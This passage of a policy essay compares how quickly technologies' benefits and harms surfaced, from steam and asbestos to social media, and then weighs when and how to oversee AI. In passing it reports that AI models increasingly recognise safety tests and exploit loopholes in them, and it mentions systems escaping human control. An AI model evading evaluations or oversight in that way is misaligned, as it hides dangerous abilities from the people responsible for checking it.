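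| Social media (2004) | Bullying / teenage depression | 7 | None visible | 0 / 7 | 2 / 13* | 10* / none yet | 4 / 21 |
| Generative AI (2020) | Sexual deepfakes / deaths after chatbot use | 5* | Disputed | −3 / −44 | −3 / 3 | −1 / none yet | −1 / 5 |

Some of generative AI's numbers are negative because its year 0 is the customer-support assistant of 2020, and hobbyists were already making deepfakes in 2017. The 1922 warning about leaded petrol concerned exhaust dust in general and did not mention children's intelligence. The first mesothelioma injury may have occurred before year 81, because Gee and Greenberg mention cases among people exposed to asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s. The table leaves out global warming, which most experts accepted about 220 years after Watt's first engines.

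### First injury against first gain

In six of the eight cases, the first buyers benefited before the first known injury. CFCs are one of the six because nobody can identify their victims. The exceptions are generative AI and leaded petrol, which poisoned men making it before the first public sale. Both exceptions are debatable, because benefits came first in all eight cases if we count only harm to customers and the public and treat deepfakes as an older technology.

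This favours the intuition that benefits surface first, but the comparison is biased toward that result. People buy a product because they expect to gain from it, so the first gain falls in year 0 almost by definition. A harm can come earlier only if it affects workers or bystanders before the first sale.

The size of the gap between benefit and harm is more informative. Electricity killed a man about a year after it first lit a ship. Two years after Facebook opened, a teenager died after being bullied on MySpace. Steam's 27-year gap overstates the delay, because the boiler that burst in 1803 was a high-pressure type only a few years old.

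### Accepted evidence against the national gain

Only steam, electric power and computers have a dated national productivity gain. Experts accepted the danger of boiler explosions about 20 years before the gain from steam, of shocks and fires about 40 years before the gain from electricity, and of computer break-ins about 7 years before the gain from computers. In all three cases, then, the quick harms surfaced before the national benefit. Generative AI will be a fourth case, because evidence of harm from deepfakes was available by 2019 and economists still disagree about whether a national gain has begun.

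For slow harms the result reverses, and benefits surfaced first in all three cases. Experts did not accept that coal smoke killed people until nearly a century after steam's national gain. Power stations burned coal too, and experts accepted the danger some thirty years after the electric factories' surge. The evidence on routine jobs came about eight years after the computer surge and is still disputed. At the national scale, whether harms or benefits surface first therefore depends on which harm the historian picks.

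### What makes a harm slow to recognise

Leaded petrol offers the cleanest comparison because the same product caused both quick and delayed harm. Experts took about a year to accept that the concentrated additive killed the men who made it, and more than fifty years to accept that exhaust lowered children's IQs. The company and its commercial interests were the same in both cases, but the harm to children took longer to appear after exposure and was harder to link to it.

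That time can be very long. Gee and Greenberg describe a London surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47. As a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973, he had used tunnels under the Middlesex Hospital where damaged pipe insulation was shedding blue asbestos, but no examination in 1973 could have found anything wrong with him.

Victims and doctors can identify the cause of a disease more easily if the disease is otherwise rare. Mesothelioma is rare without asbestos, so a few dozen cases near South African asbestos mines were enough to raise the alarm. Lung cancer was also fairly uncommon in 1938, when the German authorities accepted that asbestos caused it. As smoking spread, doctors had another possible explanation for each case, and the link to asbestos became harder to prove. Yet smoking made asbestos more dangerous. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five and smoking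 alone by about ten, but together they multiplied it by more than fifty.

For a harm to surface, somebody also has to be counting cases. In the 1920s a Rochdale doctor was seeing 10 to 12 cases of asbestos poisoning a year, but the government did not survey the workforce until 1928. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* gives a worse example from Britain. Scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. The government did not start testing whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989, and never surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle people were eating. Officials meanwhile cited the absence of evidence as reassurance. The tests eventually showed that cows did infect their calves. Monitoring can also succeed by luck. The scientists who found the ozone hole were measuring Antarctic air for other reasons.

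Who funds research affects what it finds, and Ethyl funded Robert Kehoe's studies of leaded petrol. The two studies that settled the mesothelioma question used a trade union's files and a hospital's records, which no asbestos company controlled. The University of Cambridge reports that the psychologist Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell see a similar problem in digital technology. They argue that technology companies leave safety research to outside scientists, who have a fraction of the money, and then obstruct their access to data. Some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the research that could provide it.

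Fast adoption leaves researchers with no unexposed people to compare with exposed ones, and it makes a product harder to replace. The European Environment Agency blames near-monopolies in asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs for prolonging the harm, because the products' prices left out the damage they caused, which made substitutes look expensive.

Quick harms are sometimes an early sign of slow ones. The European Environment Agency found that obvious short-term effects came before chronic ones, often by decades, for asbestos, benzene, radiation and several other hazards. The deaths of 1924 fit this pattern. But there were no such early signs for CFCs and BSE, so a product with no quick harms may still have slow ones.

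People also tend to recognize a technology's harms in stages, so more harms will probably emerge after a young technology's first is accepted. Researchers linked asbestos to lung scarring, then to lung cancer, then to mesothelioma. They now link lead to heart disease in adults as well as lower IQs in children.

### What makes a gain slow to appear

The quick gains came to people who had to change only one thing. A shipowner replaced oil lamps with electric ones, and a family replaced a poisonous refrigerator with a safer one. The slow gains depended on other people's investments as well as the buyer's. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that a car is of little use without roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Factory owners needed new buildings to benefit fully from electric motors, and offices needed new procedures to benefit fully from computers.

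Statisticians mostly record the slow benefits, such as extra output from a rebuilt factory. The national accounts barely register an hour on a free website or the safety of a refrigerator with a nontoxic coolant, so benefits look later than they were. Social media reached half of American adults in seven years without ever producing a visible national gain.

The official record of harm has the opposite bias, toward quick harms, because it captures explosions and electrocutions far better than slightly higher death rates. Comparing the two records therefore means comparing the slowest benefits with the quickest harms, which partly explains why the evidence that harms come first looks so strong at the national scale.

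### Delay before and after the evidence

For five slow harms, the years from first wide use to an effective restriction divide into three stretches:

| Harm | Before any credible warning | From warning to accepted evidence | From accepted evidence to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis (British rules, 1932) | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Mesothelioma (British ban, 1999) | 60 | 4 | 35 |
| Coal smoke (Clean Air Act, 1956) | 0 | 120 | 4 |
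| Lead and children's IQs (American ban, 1996) | 0 | 50 | 17 |
| Ozone loss (Montreal limits, 1989) | 36 | 14 | 1 |

Across all the cases, about 26 per cent of the total delay came before anyone gave a warning, 58 per cent between the warning and accepted evidence, and 16 per cent afterwards. Coal smoke dominates these totals, and without it the shares are 39, 39 and 22 per cent. The dates are rough, and the row for lead makes the warning look faster than it was, but with or without coal smoke, most of the delay came before experts agreed.

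That seems to contradict the preface to the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface as saying that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. The disagreement is about the middle column, where somebody had given a warning and governments could have paid for the research that would have tested it.

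The agency calls it "institutional ignorance" when somebody in society has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not, and "societal ignorance" when nobody has it. CFCs before 1974 were a case of societal ignorance. Asbestos was hardly a case of either, because Lucy Deane's warning appeared in an official report that circulated widely among policymakers. Other women inspectors repeated the warning in 1909 and 1910, and nobody refuted them.

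Better politics could not have removed all of the delay in the middle column, though. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole only in 1985, eleven years after the theory of ozone loss, and needed about three more years to explain it and agree that CFCs caused it. The 30-year delay for asbestosis is much harder to excuse, because a survey of 363 workers settled the question as soon as somebody carried it out.

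### Alleged false alarms

Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs are in the table because their harms proved real, so the table leaves out warnings that came to nothing. Hansen and Tickner tried to correct for this in their review of 88 alleged false alarms, which accepted only four as genuine. They collected the cases from books, articles and interviews, and a handful of critics of regulation supplied most of them. They then compared each case with reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization.

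Many cases did not qualify because the danger was real. Critics had called acid rain a myth, but an American government programme found that it damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. Other cases did not qualify because no government had acted. Health agencies, for example, kept recommending the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine throughout the scare over it.

The four accepted cases show that false alarms also take time to disprove. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until a clearer signal came, but the advisory committee never really discussed it. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine, and the rare nerve disease Guillain-Barré syndrome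 appeared in one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else. The epidemic never came, and the alarm proved false within one flu season. The alarm over food irradiation took longer to disprove. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, and the review that settled the safety question came out in 1981.

Critics think the count of four is too low. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the review labelled uncertain risks as real. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Cox argued that even a risk that doesn't exist could count as real by those standards.

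On the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance called the "high confidence" threshold a subjective judgement and complained that the review left genetically modified crops and mobile phones unsettled. It also said the review treated the MMR scare as unsettled, but the chapter places it among the alarms on which no government acted. The Alliance's underlying point still holds. Parents who refused the vaccine put their children at risk without any regulation, so a definition that requires government action leaves out some of the harm false alarms do.

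The share of false alarms depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Of the 88 cases, about 29 were real risks and about 29 were unsettled. If only the settled cases count, false alarms make up 4 in 33, or 12 per cent. If every unsettled case had led to regulation and eventually proved harmless, the share would be 33 in 62, or 53 per cent. Neither figure measures how often new warnings turn out to be wrong. That would require a list of all warnings, including forgotten ones, and nobody has compiled one.

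### Technology panics

Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, select the opposite kind of case, fears that faded. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, they describe a cycle in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks when journalists and politicians take it up, and fades as people become familiar with the product. American newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and runaways in the 1880s and jazz for murder in the 1920s. Grady and Castro conclude that governments should pause new rules aimed at generative AI until the fear subsides.

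Their examples are books, recorded sound and films. None of these could explode or poison anyone, and all became accepted, so the sample excludes technologies that people were right to fear. They also treat fading fear as a sign that it was exaggerated, but fear can fade because the danger has been reduced. Americans stopped worrying about overhead wires after cities had removed many of them. Familiarity can also reduce fear when the danger hasn't changed. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* finds that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

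Asbestos went through the cycle in reverse. The public paid little attention to it when it was new, and the British and American media began covering it in 1964, when it was already widespread in buildings and the evidence of harm was strong.

Orben (2020) argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that these fears recur because scientists have no theory that carries over from one technology to the next. When worries about a new technology spread, politicians ask scientists to resolve them, and the scientists start from scratch. Before they finish, the public's attention has moved to a newer product. Radio, for example, spread quickly in the United States, where people owned about 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on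 radio and film.

Orben mainly criticizes the research. If she is right, the end of the radio panic is poor evidence that radio was harmless, because people may have stopped worrying without settling the question. The resemblance between old fears about radio and current ones about social media is equally weak evidence about whether social media is harmful, because parents would probably worry in much the same way whether or not the product hurt their children.

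### Faster adoption, slower proof

Technologies now reach new countries much sooner than they used to. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries had adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Their lag runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and the averages for six technologies show the trend:

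| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all the technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1 per cent with each later year of invention, so it halves roughly every 62 years. Solar power and electric cars, with lags of 56 and 37 years, are exceptions because both existed long before they were cheap.

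The newest figures probably make adoption look faster than it is. 4G launched in 2009, so no lag measured by 2023 could be longer than 14 years, and the average leaves out countries that have yet to adopt it. The 4G figure also counts everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Even after a technology arrives, developing countries use it on average about half as intensively as rich ones, although the gap has closed for mobile networks.

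Detection has sped up for quick harms. Engineers needed more than thirty years to understand why high-pressure boilers burst, whereas researchers documented the spread of sexual deepfakes within about two years of their appearance. Detection of slow harms shows no clear trend. Asbestosis took about 30 years to detect, and ozone loss, a generation later, took about 50. Experts still disagree about teenage depression 15 years after the first warning. Scientists have far better instruments and records than Merewether had, but these do not shorten the latency of a cancer that takes 40 years to appear.

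A harm that takes fifteen to twenty years to prove can therefore reach more people in that time than it used to. Nineteen years after electric light first went on sale, about 3 per cent of American homes had it. Fifteen years after Facebook opened, more than 70 per cent of American adults used social media. Digital products also change while scientists study them, and Matias warns that research can be out of date before it is published.

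### What eight cases can establish

Eight cases are enough to refute any claim that harms always surface early or always surface late, because electric shocks surfaced early and the damage from CFCs surfaced late.

Eight cases are too few to show how often benefits or harms come first. If a coin toss decided the order in each case, benefits would come first in at least six of the eight about one time in seven (37/256). The cases are also not fully independent. The same chemist, Thomas Midgley, led the teams that developed leaded petrol and CFC refrigerants. Steam engines and power stations both burned coal, and social media and generative AI both run on computers.

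The selection is biased in both directions, because the general-purpose technologies were included for their success and the three single products for the damage they did. This bias affects comparisons within one technology less, since the success of petrol engines and the notoriety of lead are the same for the factory workers as for the children. The contrast between a lag of one year for the workers and more than fifty for the children is therefore better evidence about what delays recognition than any count across the eight rows.

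## When to start overseeing AI

Proof of a slow harm may take decades, but a government that acts on an early warning may restrict something harmless. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can control it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow".

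*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could predict how it would affect air quality or social life. Decades later the effects were clear, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

The example also lists lead in petrol among the things nobody could have foreseen in 1908. That is true only because leaded petrol did not exist until 1921. William Mansfield Clark warned about it the following year. Even when people can't predict what a broad technology will lead to, they may be able to predict the harm from a particular product once someone proposes it.

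### Easily corrected decisions

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe how a country might build many small power stations instead of a few huge ones, or prefer equipment with low fixed costs, so that it loses less if the choice turns out badly. In return, it gives up some economies of scale.

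Collingridge also worried that a few experts could dominate a field and protect its mistakes from criticism. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after the physiologist whose industry-funded studies made lead in the body look natural.

Croy objects that Collingridge's advice requires the foresight he said people lack. Flexibility costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how serious the mistakes are likely to be. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy proposes the more modest rule of making sure that some of the options under development are easy to correct. This rule would have helped with leaded petrol. The continued search for alternatives that Charles-Edward Winslow wanted in 1926 would have cost little even if lead had proved harmless.

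The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology often causes harm in a familiar way, and gives the example of pollutants from burning fuel, which scientists can trace however novel the engine is. Governments have done worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond, and with technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Generative AI has some problems of each type. Fraud with a cloned voice is a familiar kind of harm, but nobody has long experience of what happens when a billion people consult the same few chatbots.

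### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

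Collingridge was mainly concerned with technologies becoming hard to change, but the same can happen to rules. Sweden, for example, took nine years to cut back its licences for computer files.

AI developers can learn about some risks by testing a model before release, which makers of asbestos and CFCs hardly did with their products. But Bengio and colleagues report that such tests have become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

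### What the lags cost

A simple sum shows what a delay can cost. If a technology does the same damage every year, the total is:

harm = yearly damage × (detection lag + action lag + unwinding lag)

Some of this harm is already committed when the government acts, because damage continues through the unwinding lag whatever anybody does. Take two invented products that each injure 100 people a year. One causes burns, which doctors notice at once, and the other causes a disease that takes decades to appear:

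| | Acute harm | Latent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag (years) | 1 | 30 |
| Action lag (years) | 3 | 10 |
| Unwinding lag (years) | 1 | 20 |
| Total injuries | 500 | 6,000 |
| Total injuries if monitoring halves the detection lag | 450 | 4,500 |
| Reduction (%) | 10 | 25 |

The latent harm injures twelve times as many people, although it is no worse in any single year. Monitoring also prevents far more of it.

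Monitoring helps even more if use of the product is growing. Suppose yearly injuries start at 100, double every ten years until the government restricts the product, and then stay level until the damage ends. In that case, the latent harm injures about 53,600 people, and halving its detection lag cuts that by two-thirds, to about 18,000. For the acute harm, the reduction is only 12 per cent, because use hardly grows before the government acts.

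Damage usually tapers off after a restriction, so the sum overstates the total by counting the whole unwinding lag at the full rate. Monitoring can't make a disease appear sooner, so it can halve the detection lag only where people were slow to look, as with asbestosis. It doesn't help if governments are slow to act on the results, as Britain was with mesothelioma.

The sum also leaves out the benefits that people lose when a government restricts something harmless. That loss can be large under a ban but is close to zero under monitoring. Economists have built models to weigh a technology's benefits against its possible harms.

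### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, people find out at an unpredictable time, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage in those sectors is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

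In this model people learn only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. If the initial probability of disaster is *p* and a disaster that is coming arrives at rate λ, the probability after *t* quiet years is:

*p*e^(−λ*t*) / (1 − *p* + *p*e^(−λ*t*))

Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20 per cent probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05 a year). After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to 8.4 per cent, and after 40 years it falls to 3.3 per cent.

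A sector should switch to a new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected damage from getting stuck with a harmful one. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage therefore switch first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. Waiting has option value because some sectors cannot undo the switch, and they can decide better once people know more.

Surprisingly, the best path in the model takes longer to reach every sector when the new technology improves faster. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 per cent. The faster-improving technology would do more damage if it went wrong. Its benefits also grow almost as fast as the 4 per cent a year at which the model discounts the future, so delaying them loses little value. By the model's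 formula, the first sectors should still switch earlier with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it overtakes the old one sooner.

These figures are not advice on AI. In the example, both technologies start out equally good, so nobody gains from switching at first, even if the new one is perfectly safe. The conclusion about growth also depends on damage rising with capability and exceeding the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the right values are very uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if rules or other measures prevented misuse.

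Acemoglu and Lensman's more robust finding is that companies adopt a new technology too early when other people bear part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the harms. A single tax rate may not work, because the most harmful uses can also be among the most profitable. They suggest a regulatory sandbox instead, in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date.

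### Learning by use

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that people learn about harms simply by waiting. If they discover harms only by using the technology, they learn nothing about them by delaying adoption.

Gans's model has two periods. Full use of the technology brings a benefit in each period, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage larger than the benefit. The more people use it in the first period, the likelier they are to discover the harm before the second. In the invented example below, the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and next period's results count for 90 per cent of today's. The table gives the highest probability of harm at which full use from the start is best:

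| How people learn about the harm | They can stop later | They cannot stop later |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | 25% | 25% |
| By using the technology | 39% | 15% |
| In a laboratory that finds half of all real harms | 25% | 19% |

These cutoffs come directly from the model's payoffs. Two formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft give different cutoffs because of algebra slips, but the direction of the results is the same.

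When the probability of harm is 35 per cent, people who learn from use and can stop later should adopt the technology fully. They expect to lose in the first period, but the knowledge is worth the loss. In every other case in the table, people should hold back. People who learn from use but cannot stop later should adopt it at about 69 per cent of full scale when the probability of harm is 20 per cent, and should not start when it is above 29 per cent.

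In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning by doing and learning by waiting. Some side effects appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough. The regulator in their model does not know how much the company has learned privately or exactly how much it stands to gain. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the company may scale up by each date, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

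For example, a regulator might judge from its own information that 10 million users are enough for this year and set that as the cap. The company can't exceed the cap, and if it wants fewer users, it has probably seen bad news or is waiting for more evidence, so its caution also protects the public. The regulator therefore does at least as well as if it had chosen the number of users itself, and it has no reason to abandon the rule later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this is the only rule with both properties.

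The guarantee is only as reliable as the regulator's information. A company that expects to lose little from the harm, as Ethyl did with leaded petrol, will always go right up to the cap, so the regulator gains nothing from what the company knows. If the company also funds most of the research, as Ethyl did, the regulator may set the cap far too high.

### Which kind of learning fits which harm

When to start overseeing AI depends on the kind of harm. Acute harms appear as people use a product, and rare ones appear sooner when more people use it. Gans's argument for fast adoption therefore applies to harms such as software errors or bad medical advice, provided that companies can correct the product and somebody collects the reports.

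Discovering latent harms depends more on time than on the number of users. If twice as many people had worked with asbestos in 1930, disease would have been easier to count, but no one's mesothelioma would have appeared sooner, and about twice as many people would have died of it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning takes time whatever the level of use, which is close to the truth for latent harms.

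Scientists worked out much of the danger of CFCs and tested it in the laboratory, without having to wait for skin cancers to appear. AI developers can similarly use laboratory tests to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, unless the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

Some uses of AI are also easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a chatbot in a day, and Character.AI has ended open-ended chats for under-18s. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. A school that has stopped teaching a skill may also struggle to start again if its teachers have lost it.

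### Pacing rules

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a narrower problem. Some researchers fear that AI systems will soon speed up AI research itself, and that people could lose control of the results. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI, has suggested capping the risk of catastrophe that each leading company may cause at, for example, 1 per cent a month, which adds up to 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent, over a year. But a government that slows its country's companies too much may let a rival overtake them, so it may also want to limit the delay.

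Gan asks whether a government can promise to limit both the danger of an AI model and the delay to its development. The answer depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. In his scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and the government allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. Without further safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computers working on safety, so the work takes about 17 months. No rule can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes.

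Gan favours a pacing rule under which the company spends the first months entirely on safety and then follows its original development path. It can do this partly because its computing power keeps growing. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late needs one-eighth of its computers to repeat research that would have taken half of them a year earlier. It can use the rest for safety work or to serve customers. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

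Slowing down without doing more safety research could backfire. Gan separates the danger of making a more capable model from the danger of using one. Slowing down alone leaves the danger of each advance unchanged and adds months in which a dangerous model is in use.

Most of the scenario's inputs, including the 75 per cent, are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so its results illustrate how the rules work but provide little evidence about the actual risk. The model also represents the rival as a fixed deadline, so the rival cannot respond by speeding up or slowing down.

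### Waiting for specific harms

Brian Williamson, whose opinion piece for CEPA praised the patience of the regulators of steam and electricity, wants governments to deal with AI's harms as they appear. His best example is the railway. Regulators made rules for particular dangers, many of which nobody could have predicted, and those rules still worked when diesel and electric trains replaced steam. He also prefers laws that apply whatever tool people use. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, he thinks a country may need a surveillance law but not an AI law. A rule that covers only AI could push people back to human experts who make more mistakes.

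Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by different reasoning. They expect AI to spread through the important parts of the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They want governments to collect better evidence and make society more resilient to AI's failures, and they oppose drastic limits on development.

Early rules can also do damage. Gans cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 per cent after courts opened the way to wider liability. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, add that rules can lock early assumptions into law, and that established firms have stronger incentives than the public to shape those rules in their favour. They report that advocates of light regulation cite the 1990s, when American policy shielded the internet from regulation and online commerce flourished.

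Boilers and railways hurt people in ways that everybody could see, but the same steam engines produced coal smoke, and tolerating the smoke led to deaths for more than a century. Carvão and colleagues note that people who favour precaution also cite the internet, blaming the lack of social media regulation for harm to mental health and democracy. The evidence for those harms is disputed, but waiting clearly made Australia's age limit harder to enforce.

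### Building oversight before proof

The opposing camp wants oversight to start before anyone has proved harm, because some harms cannot be undone. Its strongest example is the American ban on CFC spray cans, which came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Even so, the ozone layer over Antarctica is still decades from recovery.

Skeptics can answer that CFCs were an easy case, because the chemistry was well understood and the CFCs in spray cans were easy to replace. Nobody has a comparably precise theory of how AI would cause lasting damage, and many AI users have no substitute for it. Government action on weaker evidence sometimes causes harm, as the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 did.

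Nuclear power is a harder test, because its designers could not learn from frequent accidents. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that oversight worked anyway, because engineers built in several layers of protection and regulators had to watch only a limited number of plants run by skilled staff. The Chernobyl accident, which involved a bad design and reckless operators, killed about 35 people soon afterward and may cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths. By comparison, pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010.

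Those figures can also support the case against precaution. If strict rules or public fear led countries to build fewer nuclear plants and burn more coal, caution about nuclear accidents increased the familiar harm from coal. AI also has only some of the features that make nuclear power easier to oversee. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so regulators could monitor them fairly easily, but more than a billion people use the products in settings that no regulator can inspect.

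Opponents of early rules often argue that a country with strict rules will lose its lead to a rival. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that leads in AI do not last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country that deregulated would give up safety for a brief advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that deregulation gives a country lasting dominance, but a weaker reason to accept delays caused by rules, since a country with a small lead can lose it quickly.

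Abiri also says that environmental standards did not kill the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD", two makers of electric cars. Subsidies and cheaper batteries also contributed a lot to their success. The American emission limits of 1970 came more than sixty years after Collingridge's example of the car in 1908, so they are evidence that an established industry can survive strict rules, but not that governments should write rules early.

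### Measuring before restricting

Much of this disagreement is about restrictions. Measuring and reporting come closer to Collingridge's idea of an easily corrected decision. If a government asks AI companies for data that prove useless, it can stop asking, with little lost. A mistaken ban can deprive millions of people of a useful product, and mistakenly allowing a product can cause permanent harm.

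*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree on, recommends that governments build "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". Companies would supply data to help outside researchers study the risks. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and that most such efforts are still voluntary.

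Some measurements are possible only early. American surveys of blood lead, for example, began too late to record how much lead the worst-affected children had absorbed. Similarly, researchers cannot go back and record how well people wrote, programmed or diagnosed illness before they used AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, but many of them are young children or live in poorer countries, so they differ from users in many other ways. Non-users who are similar enough to compare with users are harder to find and are becoming scarcer.

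Croy's objection applies to measurement as well, because nobody can set out to monitor a harm they have not imagined. General records such as death registers, stored milk teeth and routine ozone readings help with this, and have proved useful for harms that few people expected when collection began. For AI, the equivalent might be regular tests of people working without AI assistance, and protected records of how people use chatbots.

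Reporting still has drawbacks. Records of private conversations could leak, as the American government's background-check files did, and small companies would find the paperwork harder than large ones would. Measurement also can't replace action when a harm would be sudden and irreversible, such as a system escaping human control, because a good record would then be of little use.

### The rules in December 2026

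The European Union's AI Act separates these kinds of oversight to some extent. Companies that make general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess risks and report serious incidents. Stricter duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were meant to start in August 2026. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices were meant to start a year later.

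An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also added the ban on nudification apps. The EU moved quickly on a visible harm and postponed duties aimed at harms that are harder to observe. Companies have more time to prepare, but more of them will already depend on these systems when the duties start.

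In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing system. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

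Testing before release could reveal some dangers earlier than waiting for injuries would. But critics say outsiders can't tell how the government decides. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Unless the tests and results are published, outside researchers can't learn from them, and companies can't predict what the government will object to.

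### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is an argument from option value, since building the tools commits nobody to using them, but a government that needed them in an emergency might not have time to build them.

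In an essay on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies have not solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, as Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce what are now voluntary commitments. OpenAI itself called that month for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop". According to Fortune (2026), it also admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

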